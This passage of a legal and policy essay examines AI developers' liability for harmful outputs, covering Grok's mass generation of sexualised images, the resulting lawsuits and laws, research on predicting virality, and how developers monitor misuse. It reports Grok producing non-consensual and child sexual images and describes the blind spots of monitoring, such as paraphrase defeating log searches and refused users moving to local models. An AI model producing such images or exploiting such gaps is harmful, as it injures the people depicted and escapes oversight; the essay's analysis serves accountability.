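The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. It classified 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in the full total. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 overall.

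The sample is large enough that chance alone would change the 3 million estimate by only about 1%. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on 101 images. Even if CCDH judged every age correctly, the true figure could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is a bigger problem. It included images of someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, regardless of whether the person was real or had consented. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably count. So 3 million is not an estimate of how many non-consensual images Grok made, although many news reports could leave that impression.

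The New York Times made a narrower estimate. Its reporters ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. This count doesn't establish whether the women consented, either. Neither estimate gives the number of victims, since users made several images of some people. But the estimates would have to be hundreds of times too high for the episode to look like a handful of users evading a safeguard.

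### How far republication law fits

In Reyes's case, the developer, the homeowner and the network each had some control, whereas xAI had almost all of it on X. xAI made Grok and owned X, whose software could recommend the images that Grok's account published.

xAI had designed Grok to reply in public, so an image could reach an audience without anyone repeating it. The question of foreseeability, which is central to Reyes's claim, therefore mostly does not arise here. Even New York's rule, which protects a first speaker from liability for what others repeat, would not cover the speaker's own publication. Section 576(c) would matter only for later copies, such as a repost by a large account.

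Notice also works differently on X. Reyes wrote to a developer that could not remove the screenshot, whereas a woman who complained to X was writing to a business that could delete the image and stop Grok from making another. Common ownership makes it harder for either X or xAI to argue that someone else controlled the remedy, but it doesn't automatically make them one defendant or prove that a complaint to X reached the engineers at xAI.

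The users bear more of the blame than the homeowner. The homeowner asked an honest question, but someone who tagged Grok under a stranger's photograph and wrote "Remove her clothes" wanted the harmful result. That person is more like a customer who commissions a libel than someone who repeats one. xAI has relied on this point in lawsuits against its own users.

It could also point to the users' role in a Section 230 defense, comparing Grok to the open comments box on Roommates.com. The comparison seems weak to me under the material-contribution test, because the user supplied a clothed photograph and a short instruction, and the model drew the body.

 

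The analogy is weakest on falsehood. Defamation requires a statement that readers could take as fact, and anyone who saw one of these images in its original thread could see the request that produced it. Few would have thought the woman had posed for it. Once a copy leaves the thread, people may well believe it is real, and republication law becomes more useful. But the woman has a complaint even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

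### The harm of making an image and the harm of spreading it

Three of the four plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California use X. A woman from Ohio alleges that Grok made and posted at least six altered images of her within two days of her posting a photograph. A man from New Jersey found two images made from a shirtless photograph of him, and a woman from South Carolina found one the day after she posted a fully clothed picture. All three reported the images to X. Quick removal would have limited their injuries, and wider circulation would worsen them.

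The court papers do not allege that the fourth plaintiff, identified as South Carolina Roe, uses X. In February 2026 she learned that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to turn pictures of her as a child into sexual images. Nobody shared those images on X, according to KQED, so a duty to remove posts could not have helped her, and only a model that refused the request would have.

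X's January restrictions mainly limited the spread of images. They kept new images off Grok's public account, while the app and website continued to produce them in private. One can defend that choice for pictures of adults by arguing that an image nobody else sees does little harm and that strict filters also block satire, art and people's edits of their own photographs. This defence is much weaker when someone makes an image to threaten the person it shows, and it fails for sexual images of children.

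German criminal law covers generating, possessing and distributing such images of children. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that the user who deliberately generates them is the main offender. The people legally responsible for the model can be liable for assisting only if they acted with at least conditional intent, which roughly means accepting that the crime might happen. In deciding whether they are liable for helping to generate the images, a court might consider how well they moderated content and whether they added features for sharing the results.

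### Where the cases stand

The influencer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her, some from photographs taken when she was a child, and that xAI did not take them down when she asked. Her claims include defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). In her complaint, she calls the images "xAI's own creation" to counter an expected Section 230 defence, The Verge (2026) reported.

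So far the parties have mostly fought over where the cases should be heard. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to sue there. A New York judge ordered her case transferred to Texas and in July refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). xAI also tried to move the California class action to Texas, but the judge in that case declined to transfer or pause it, as Law360 reported in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither decision settles whether xAI is liable.

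The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI for invasion of privacy in the High Court in London. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants the company to delete sexualised images of her and an order requiring permanent safeguards in Grok. The safeguards would stop Grok from making more of these images.

Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Grok's published instructions allegedly included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Virginia also alleges that X misled the public in January about how well its new restrictions worked. The state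 wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the companies' profits from the violations and a court order against further ones. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool and that those people should be prosecuted.

The claim about misleading statements has a practical advantage because Section 230 gives X little protection for its own words, including any promises it made about its safeguards. The states would still have to prove that those promises were false or misleading.

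Minnesota has gone furthest in regulating generation. Since 1 August 2026 it has banned apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexualised images, with penalties of up to $500,000 per unlawful access or download. xAI is challenging the law and calculates that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continues, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, so whether the law is constitutional remains undecided.

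That question is serious. xAI argues that the law could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear and political satire, such as a picture of two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) condemns nudification apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A statute limited to realistic nudity or sexual acts would avoid some of these objections but would not cover many of the images that Grok posted in January.

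| Case or law | Duty over generation | Duty over distribution |
|---|---|---|
| *St. Clair v. xAI* | Yes: safer design | Secondary: failure to remove images |
| California class action | Yes: all four plaintiffs | Yes, for the three whose images Grok posted |
| Asato's claim in London | Yes: permanent safeguards | Limited: deletion of existing images |
| Virginia and Oregon | Yes: safeguards, and honesty about them | Secondary: exposure to images on X |
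| Minnesota's law | Yes: ban on the tools | No |
| Take It Down Act | No | Yes: removal within 48 hours |

Most of the pressure on xAI therefore concerns image generation. This focus makes sense for plaintiffs because Section 230 protects a platform much more clearly when it hosts an image than when its own model makes one.

### What 272 experts thought

AI specialists in one survey also put most of the responsibility on developers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants considered 24 risks, including false information, and rated how responsible different actors were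 for addressing each one, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily").

Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI typically received 2 or 3, even though the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. The paper's results section describes users' responsibility as "moderate" at most, but its discussion says that users, deployers and infrastructure providers have moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

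These ratings don't translate directly into legal liability. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single score. An expert could give developers a 5 because they are best placed to prevent a harm, without thinking they should pay for all of it. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be more worried about it than their colleagues.

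The study also has no separate category for social networks among its seven types of actor, which include developers, deployers and users. An expert who thought that X should have removed the Grok images faster therefore could not record that view separately. One participant did compare AI developers to social media companies, arguing that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but that platforms "should bear the brunt of our concern".

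## Can anyone predict which outputs will spread?

A developer may know that some of its chatbot's false answers will reach a large audience without knowing whether the answer about Dana Reyes will be one of them. Holmes and the Restatement's commentary disagree about whether this general knowledge is enough for liability. Research on social media suggests that the total amount of spread is fairly predictable, but how far a single post will spread mostly isn't.

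### One viral falsehood a day

Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day about named people. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Rate | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about named people | | 10,000,000 |
| Answers that are false and damaging | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| False answers that users post | 1% | 100 |
| Posts that pass 100,000 views | 1% | 1 |

The developer can expect about one false answer a day to spread widely, or 365 a year. If these cases are independent of one another, about 37% of days will have none, but the annual total will fall between about 328 and 402 in 19 years out of 20. Individual cases are much harder to predict, because any particular false answer has only a one in 10,000 chance of spreading widely. Someone who predicted that none would do so would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every answer that did.

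The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rates. If users posted one false answer in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the developer could still expect about 36 cases a year. The total would vary more from year to year if the cases came in clusters, for example because the model gave thousands of people the same false answer about a politician just before an election.

Real counts are available only for the last step. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, or seven or eight known items a month in one country from all developers. People saw them tens of millions of times in total, so the average item was probably seen hundreds of thousands of times.

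### A few posts get most of the views

A tiny fraction of online content gets a large share of the views. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compares two Chinese video services. On Kuaishou, the top 0.1% of videos got 58.8% of all views, and the bottom 80% got 1.6%. Views were less concentrated on Bilibili, but its top 0.1% still got 28.9%.

Average view counts can mislead. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected a complete hour of TikTok posts, which averaged about 2,500 views. The 300 posts about medical examinations and healthcare averaged 28,800, but in such a small group a few hits could account for most of those views.

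*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern among public Facebook photos with at least five reshares. Only 2% of the photos from ordinary users reached 100 reshares, compared with 11% of those from pages (the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public entities). About half of the photos that reached a given number of reshares later doubled it. By that rule, if 1,000 photos have ten reshares each, about 500 will reach 20, about 250 will reach 40 and perhaps one will reach 10,000, but the rule can't be used to predict which one.

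The two posts that Robby Starbuck cited against Meta had roughly 600 and 1,700 views. Most posts of a chatbot's mistakes probably end up closer to those numbers than to the 300,000 views in Reyes's case.

### Predictions before anyone shares

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) made the most thorough attempt to find the limits of prediction, in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They trained models on the first three weeks and predicted how many retweets each tweet in the last week would get. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect prediction.

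Models that used only information about the content scored below 0.05, even when that information included how earlier tweets of the same link had done. A model that used basic facts about the poster, such as follower count, scored close to 0.2. Adding the poster's average number of past retweets raised the score to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with complete data. That one measure of past success did almost as well as all the others combined.

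The unexplained half could come from poor data or from luck. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of seven million accounts in which they knew exactly how contagious each item was and who had posted it first. The best possible score was about 0.93 when every item was equally contagious, but it fell to 0.60 when contagiousness varied by just 15% between items, probably because more contagious items spread more erratically. Small errors in estimating contagiousness lowered the score further. The simulation is much simpler than a real network, but it suggests that luck would still matter a lot even with better data.

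The 2016 study measured content crudely, and newer work finds that content matters more. In *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (2026), which covers over 15 million posts, predictions from the post alone had an R² of 0.40 for likes and 0.49 for comments. But shares, which matter most to Reyes, seem harder to predict. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) reports an R² of 0.27 for likes and only 0.16 for shares. For each kind of engagement, adding information about the video's content to the account's follower count and the video's age raised R² by less than 0.08.

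*Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (2026) reports a much higher score, 0.82, which came mainly from each brand's own posting history. A chatbot's developer usually has no such history. When the chatbot answers the homeowner, the developer doesn't know how many followers the homeowner has, or that a large account will see the screenshot on day three. A company such as xAI is in a better position because its chatbot replies on a network it owns.

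*OmniTrend* (2026) treats a post's popularity as the product of its appeal and its exposure. Exposure depends on who posts it, when, and how the platform delivers it. The developer can try to judge appeal but has little information about exposure, which the platform can also change. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research in which X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with users' stated values. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (November 2026) presents a model of virality on X that predicts the shape of a post's growth but not its size. The paper warns that any revision to X's algorithm could make its results out of date.

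All these studies start with material that someone has already posted, so they don't measure how often chatbot users post the answers they receive (the first 1% in the invented example). That rate matters a great deal to the legal argument because the homeowner's decision to post is the first thing the developer would have had to foresee.

### Predictions after sharing starts

Forecasts improve once people begin to share. Cheng and colleagues took 150,572 Facebook photos with at least five reshares and predicted which would reach ten. Their model was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only the timing of the early reshares was right 78.0% of the time, and one that used only the content was right 55.8% of the time. Accuracy was lower, just under 70%, for photos from ordinary users.

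They then compared separate uploads of the same photo. Some spread far more than others, but early reshares were a good predictor of which would spread furthest. Martin and colleagues call this kind of forecast "peeking" because it uses something's success today to predict its success tomorrow.

Peeking is of little use to a developer deciding whether its chatbot should give an answer, because the early counts don't exist until the answer has been given, and the platform has them. Growing from five reshares to ten is also only one doubling. The claim about Reyes went from 40 views to 300,000, which is almost 13 doublings.

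### Do AI-made posts spread further?

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral reported in 2018 that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter. More recent European figures show a similar pattern. According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, low-credibility accounts on X get about ten times as many interactions per post as high-credibility accounts of similar size. The ratio is about two on TikTok, and LinkedIn shows no significant difference. These figures compare accounts, so they don't show that a particular falsehood does better than a particular truth. Platforms also make such research difficult. According to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), only LinkedIn supplied the random sample of posts the researchers had requested.

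The best evidence on AI-made falsehoods comes from X's Community Notes, a system in which users write notes explaining why a post is misleading. X shows a note publicly if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts with notes rated helpful, from January 2023 to January 2025. The researchers used a language model to read the notes and found that 7.3% of the posts contained AI-made material.

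Those posts received 15.9% more reposts and 12.3% more impressions (times X displayed them) than other misleading posts, after the researchers allowed for topic, tone, media type and account size. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used a larger set of notes on images and videos, running to January 2026. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by engagement as among all image posts. For videos, the ratio was 1.25. Likes made up more of this engagement than reposts or replies, so engagement may overstate how much people shared the material.

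A small study of TikTok, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), found a similar difference. In top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, users sent AI imagery to other people about 1.15 times as often as other content.

For text, some evidence suggests that AI output attracts less engagement than human writing. On the blogging site Medium, posts that a detector classified as AI-written averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for other posts, according to *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024). The gap appeared both among writers with few followers and among those with many.

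Telling people that AI made something can also reduce its appeal. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 people saw posts with different labels. When an emotional post was labelled "AI-generated", emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower than when the same post was presented as human work. For informative posts, the drop was about 27 points. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer usually shows where it came from, which might slow its spread. But the experiments didn't test accusations against a neighbour. Stanusch and colleagues also found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok.

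The Community Notes studies are seriously limited because they can count a post as AI-made only if somebody noticed that it was. Convincing fakes that nobody questioned are missing from the data, and an AI-made post may be counted as human work if the note's writer says only that it is false. The method may also exaggerate the spread of AI-made posts. If AI fakes are harder to recognise, more people may have to see them before someone writes a note, so the ones in the data would be unusually popular. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made images took about 11.7 hours to get a first note, compared with 9.4 hours for real images with false captions, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

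Detection software can examine the posts themselves instead of relying on notes. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, applied detectors to posts about the 2024 US election and classified about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts as AI-made. The text figure is sensitive to detector error, since wrongly flagging just 1% of human-written posts would account for most of it. They also found that 10% of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of the AI images shared. Much of the spread may therefore depend on a small group of users whom a developer can't easily identify.

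### What a developer can know when the model answers

Some features that make output more likely to spread are visible before anyone posts it. In the data from Drolsbach and colleagues, posts with images received 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos received 46% more. Posts with a negative tone received 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones, and posts about crime also received more. An accusation of fraud is negative and about crime, so the developer had some reason to think that the answer about Reyes was more likely to be shared than an answer about Reyes's opening hours.

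These effects are too small to identify which answers will go viral. In the researchers' model, a negative post with an image would receive about 64% more reposts than a neutral post without one. If the odds of passing 100,000 views rose by the same proportion, a one in 10,000 chance would become about one in 6,100.

The evidence is weaker that naming a private individual or using a realistic image helps a post spread. Drolsbach and colleagues did not measure whether posts named a private individual. A realistic image may deceive more people, but in that study the posts that seemed least believable received more likes and impressions than the more believable ones, perhaps because many were jokes.

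A request for something to post could matter far more than any of these, because it raises the chance that the answer leaves the conversation. Suppose that when users ask for a social media post and get a false one, they publish it half the time instead of 1% of the time. With the other invented rates unchanged, the chance that such an answer passes 100,000 views rises from one in 10,000 to one in 200. For a chatbot that publishes its replies automatically, as Grok's account did on X, the chance of posting is 100%.

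### What counts as foreseeable

On this evidence, developers can foresee that some false accusations will spread widely, but usually not which ones. That could be enough under the Restatement's commentary. The form of the repetition shouldn't be an obstacle under *Chandler*, since a screenshot on a social network isn't a surprising way to repeat a chatbot's answer.

A court would reach the opposite result if it asked, as Lord Justice Laws did in the Beckham case, whether this particular answer was likely to be repeated. Lord Justice Waller's test of a "significant risk" falls in between. The homeowner's small post might meet that test if users share accusations much more often than the invented 1%, but the 300,000 views almost certainly wouldn't.

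Totals are more useful in deciding whether the developer was careless, because a court can then consider all the harm a precaution would have prevented. If each viral case costs its victim $100,000, as in Reyes's example, one case a day comes to $36.5 million a year, or one cent per answer if the developer's system gives ten million answers a day. A precaution that prevented all these cases for less than a cent per answer would be worth taking, even though the developer could never say whom it had protected.

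Reyes would still have to connect the developer's carelessness to the reposts. That would be easier if the prompt asked for a post, but such a prompt wouldn't give the developer reason to expect an audience of 300,000.

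## What developers can see after release

A developer that can't predict which false answers will spread might still find out afterwards. Deployment monitoring means observing how people use a released model and what happens as a result. It works fairly well inside the developer's own service, but once a user copies an answer somewhere else, the developer knows little more than anyone with a search engine.

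### Inside the service

Monitoring starts with logs. When the homeowner asks about Dana Reyes, the service normally stores the question, answer, time and account. How long it keeps them depends on the product and the customer's contract.

Many services also run classifiers on requests and answers. These models recognise particular kinds of content, and can block an answer or flag the conversation for a person to review. Most of them target misuse, such as requests for malware or sexual images of children, so the homeowner's honest question would probably pass every check. The answer would probably pass too, because a false sentence about a fraud conviction reads the same as a true one, and only a check against court records could show whether the conviction exists.

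Investigators also compare conversations across an account or a group of accounts. OpenAI (2025) described this as looking at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". A single request for a political tweet is ordinary, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in Kenya who repeatedly asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion. Another user, in Bangladesh, rotated through 29 accounts and ran a program called "fake_news_3.py". Investigators would find no such pattern in the homeowner's case, because the homeowner asked one question from one account.

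Developers also want to know what ordinary users are doing without having staff read their conversations. In 2024, Anthropic introduced a system for this called Clio. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and a further check removes descriptions that might still identify someone. Anthropic's analysts used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless by itself.

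Other developers have since built similar tools. In 2025 OpenAI and a group of economists used automated classifiers to study a large sample of ChatGPT messages without anyone reading them. Google researchers proposed a system called Urania, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result.

Such tools can show a developer that many people ask about builders, but not the false answer about Reyes, because they are designed to remove names and rare conversations.

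### Tips and searches outside the service

Developers learn most of what happens next from other people. Users report bad answers, victims write letters, as Reyes did, and social networks pass on leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from Meta and led to a user who was writing articles about African politics. News sites had published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. A group called All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Russian operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic.

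Investigators can then search the public internet for text from the logs. An exact match is strong evidence that someone posted the model's output, but small edits can prevent one. In the Godsin case, someone removed the long dashes from a ChatGPT article before a Ghanaian site published it, which left a garbled sentence. OpenAI's investigators still recognised the article, but a thorough paraphrase would have been much harder to find.

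### Seven tweets from one prompt

The operation OpenAI named "Fish Food" shows how logs and public searches can be used together. OpenAI banned several accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. The main user generally wrote prompts in Russian and asked for batches of short comments in English. At least once, a single prompt produced seven tweets.

| What OpenAI knew | How it knew |
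|---|---|
| One prompt produced all seven tweets | Its own logs |
| Six different X accounts posted six of them | Searches of X |
| One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57 | X's public statistics |
| The first account had over 600,000 followers and the other had 827 | Public profiles |
| The user was drafting proposals for influence campaigns in Africa, one with a budget of up to $600,000 a year | Its own logs |
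| How the tweets got from the user to the six accounts | It could not confirm this |
| Whether the African campaigns went ahead | It found no sign of them |

The most popular tweet had at least 2,600 times as many views as the least popular one. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. The six tweets can't establish what difference AI authorship makes, because a model wrote all of them. But the result fits Martin and colleagues' finding that who posts something predicts how far it spreads better than its content does.

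Neither company could have traced the whole episode from its own records. OpenAI's logs did not distinguish the tweet that reached 150,000 views from the one that reached 57, and X could not tell from its view counts that one prompt had produced all six tweets.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both summarise reach with the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published at the Brookings Institution in 2020, before joining OpenAI. *The Breakout Scale* bases the scale on evidence that outsiders can observe while an operation is still under way.

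| Category | Nimmo's definition | Operation that a developer placed there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify the material | The Godsin articles |
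| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | – |

Most operations in these reports reached few real people. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic found little sign that anyone engaged with most of them. Developers also have some freedom in choosing an operation's category. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. That seems high under Nimmo's definition, since Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience.

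OpenAI disclosed Dark Clark in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. Dark Clark was the first operation the company had placed in Category Five. In May the operators had released a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*.

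OpenAI had unusually direct evidence of this operation's reach because the operators used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. But the operators had a reason to exaggerate, and Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that in some reports they inflated their successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI confirmed some claims from public sources. The operators said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about Ukraine, then placed press stories about them. OpenAI found the stories, one of which had drawn a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

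A Category Five rating applies to the whole operation, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's output reached a Category Five audience. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI in most cases did not see the operators using its models to make campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operators ran a research centre in Latin America, and that much of what it published was original work by local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The rating would therefore be poor evidence of how much of the harm OpenAI should answer for.

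The scale also measures exposure rather than effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that assessing influence rigorously requires comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without it. Developers don't attempt that comparison in their reports, and it would be very difficult to make with public data.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises the separate problem that some operations don't need a large audience. In one example from Anthropic's 2026 report, an Iranian opposition network had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, but such a conversation could endanger someone inside Iran even if nobody else saw it.

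Reyes's case would get a low rating for a similar reason. The claim got 300,000 views but only on one network, so it would be in Category Two at most. If a local newspaper with 3,000 readers had repeated it, the rating would have risen to Category Four. The scale suits its original purpose of comparing propaganda campaigns, but a court could not use it to estimate the damage to a builder.

### Where developers cannot look

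Developers can see almost nothing of how people use a model once they release its weights, the files needed to run it. People who download the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs.

A Chinese case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how a refusal can move activity to places the developer can't see. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only through this request. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. OpenAI then found memes with the campaign's hashtag on public sites. The most popular one it could find on the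 art site Pixiv had 108 views.

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want such terms. If the home-repair website from the first version of Reyes's case had a contract like this, the developer would have nothing to search when Reyes's letter arrived. Reyes would need to write to the website instead, since it might have its own records.

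Developers can count visits to a shared conversation link because it leads back to their site, but people can view a screenshot without visiting the site. A screenshot includes no account name or conversation number unless they were on the screen, and an ordinary text search may miss the words inside it.

Private messages are even harder for developers to see. If the homeowner had sent the screenshot to a neighbourhood WhatsApp group, the developer could not have seen it, and encryption would have prevented even WhatsApp from reading it. OpenAI had a similar problem with email when it banned a small group of accounts, probably in China, that had drafted messages to American officials and policy analysts. It could not determine whether anyone had sent them. In another case, OpenAI placed the public part of an operation at the low end of Category Two but said it had too little evidence to judge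 the covert part.

### What the developer would know about Reyes

If the developer still has its logs on day two, an employee could search them for "Dana Reyes", find the homeowner's conversation, and check whether anyone else received the same answer. The logs might show that the homeowner pressed a button to copy or share the answer, but not whether the homeowner took a screenshot.

The logs don't change on day three, when the large account reposts the picture. Anthropic says its visibility into influence operations "ends once it’s live", and the same is true here. By day seven, an employee who searched the social network for Reyes's name would probably find the repost, at least if the caption included the name. But the employee would need a reason to look again after dealing with the letter.

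The developer could learn about the spread most easily if Reyes sent it links. Reyes knew about the homeowner's post by day two and could have included a link to it in the letter. The developer could then have seen that the post had 40 views, contacted the homeowner quickly and checked the post again later in the week.

### Should developers have to look?

The best argument for a duty to monitor how output spreads is that only the developer can connect public harm to the model's behavior. A social network can see that a screenshot is popular, but the developer can check what question produced it, how many other people received the same answer, and whether changing the model would prevent that answer. A company that studied a few thousand public screenshots of its chatbot's mistakes might find that most of the harmful ones involved criminal accusations, and could then focus its precautions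 there.

Other industries already have similar duties. American drug manufacturers must collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale, because trials are too small to reveal rare ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that developers can follow output across the internet when they choose to, though they have done so mostly in cases of propaganda, fraud and hacking.

The main argument against matching posts to chatbot conversations is privacy. To match an anonymous post, the developer has to link the poster to an account, and often to an email address and a payment card. The poster might be a dissident who used a chatbot to translate a leaflet, or an employee who asked it about a dishonest boss. Most people who post chatbot answers are doing nothing wrong. A company that routinely matched posts to accounts would create a record of their speech that governments could demand and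 hackers could steal.

Developers may also be tempted to watch their critics. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a group of X accounts that claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI called the claims false and concluded that the accounts were probably part of a Chinese influence network, although none appeared to have posted text from its models. Its evidence was reasonable, because the accounts were new, had few followers, and repeatedly promoted posts from accounts that did use ChatGPT text. X had also independently suspended some of them. Even so, a legal duty to monitor what people say about a chatbot would give its maker a permanent excuse to investigate complaints about the company.

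OpenAI and Anthropic employ specialist investigators, but a firm with five employees can't search every social network for its chatbot's mistakes. The duty would be much more manageable if it began only with a credible complaint about a serious accusation. If checking the logs and a linked post took 15 minutes, a small firm with one such complaint a week would spend about an hour a month on them. A large developer with 50 a day would need roughly two full-time employees.

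A narrow duty of that kind seems justified, and so does occasional research on public posts that doesn't try to identify who wrote them. A general duty to track every output would intrude on many lawful users to find a few harmful posts, and would still miss private messages.

### When looking creates liability

Even a developer that wants to monitor has a legal reason to hesitate, because any search might produce evidence for a future claimant. The CompuServe and Prodigy rulings of the 1990s show how the law can discourage a company from monitoring.

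In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the claimants sued CompuServe over statements in *Rumorville*, a newsletter it carried, which had called a rival publication a "start-up scam". CompuServe won without a trial because the claimants had no evidence that it knew or had reason to know about the statements.

Prodigy had been more careful than CompuServe. It advertised itself as a family-friendly service, screened messages for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user posted on one of its boards, accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the court held Prodigy's precautions against it, so CompuServe had done better by not reading the newsletter than Prodigy did by trying to supervise its users. The brokerage's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so deleting the accusation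 might also have been a mistake.

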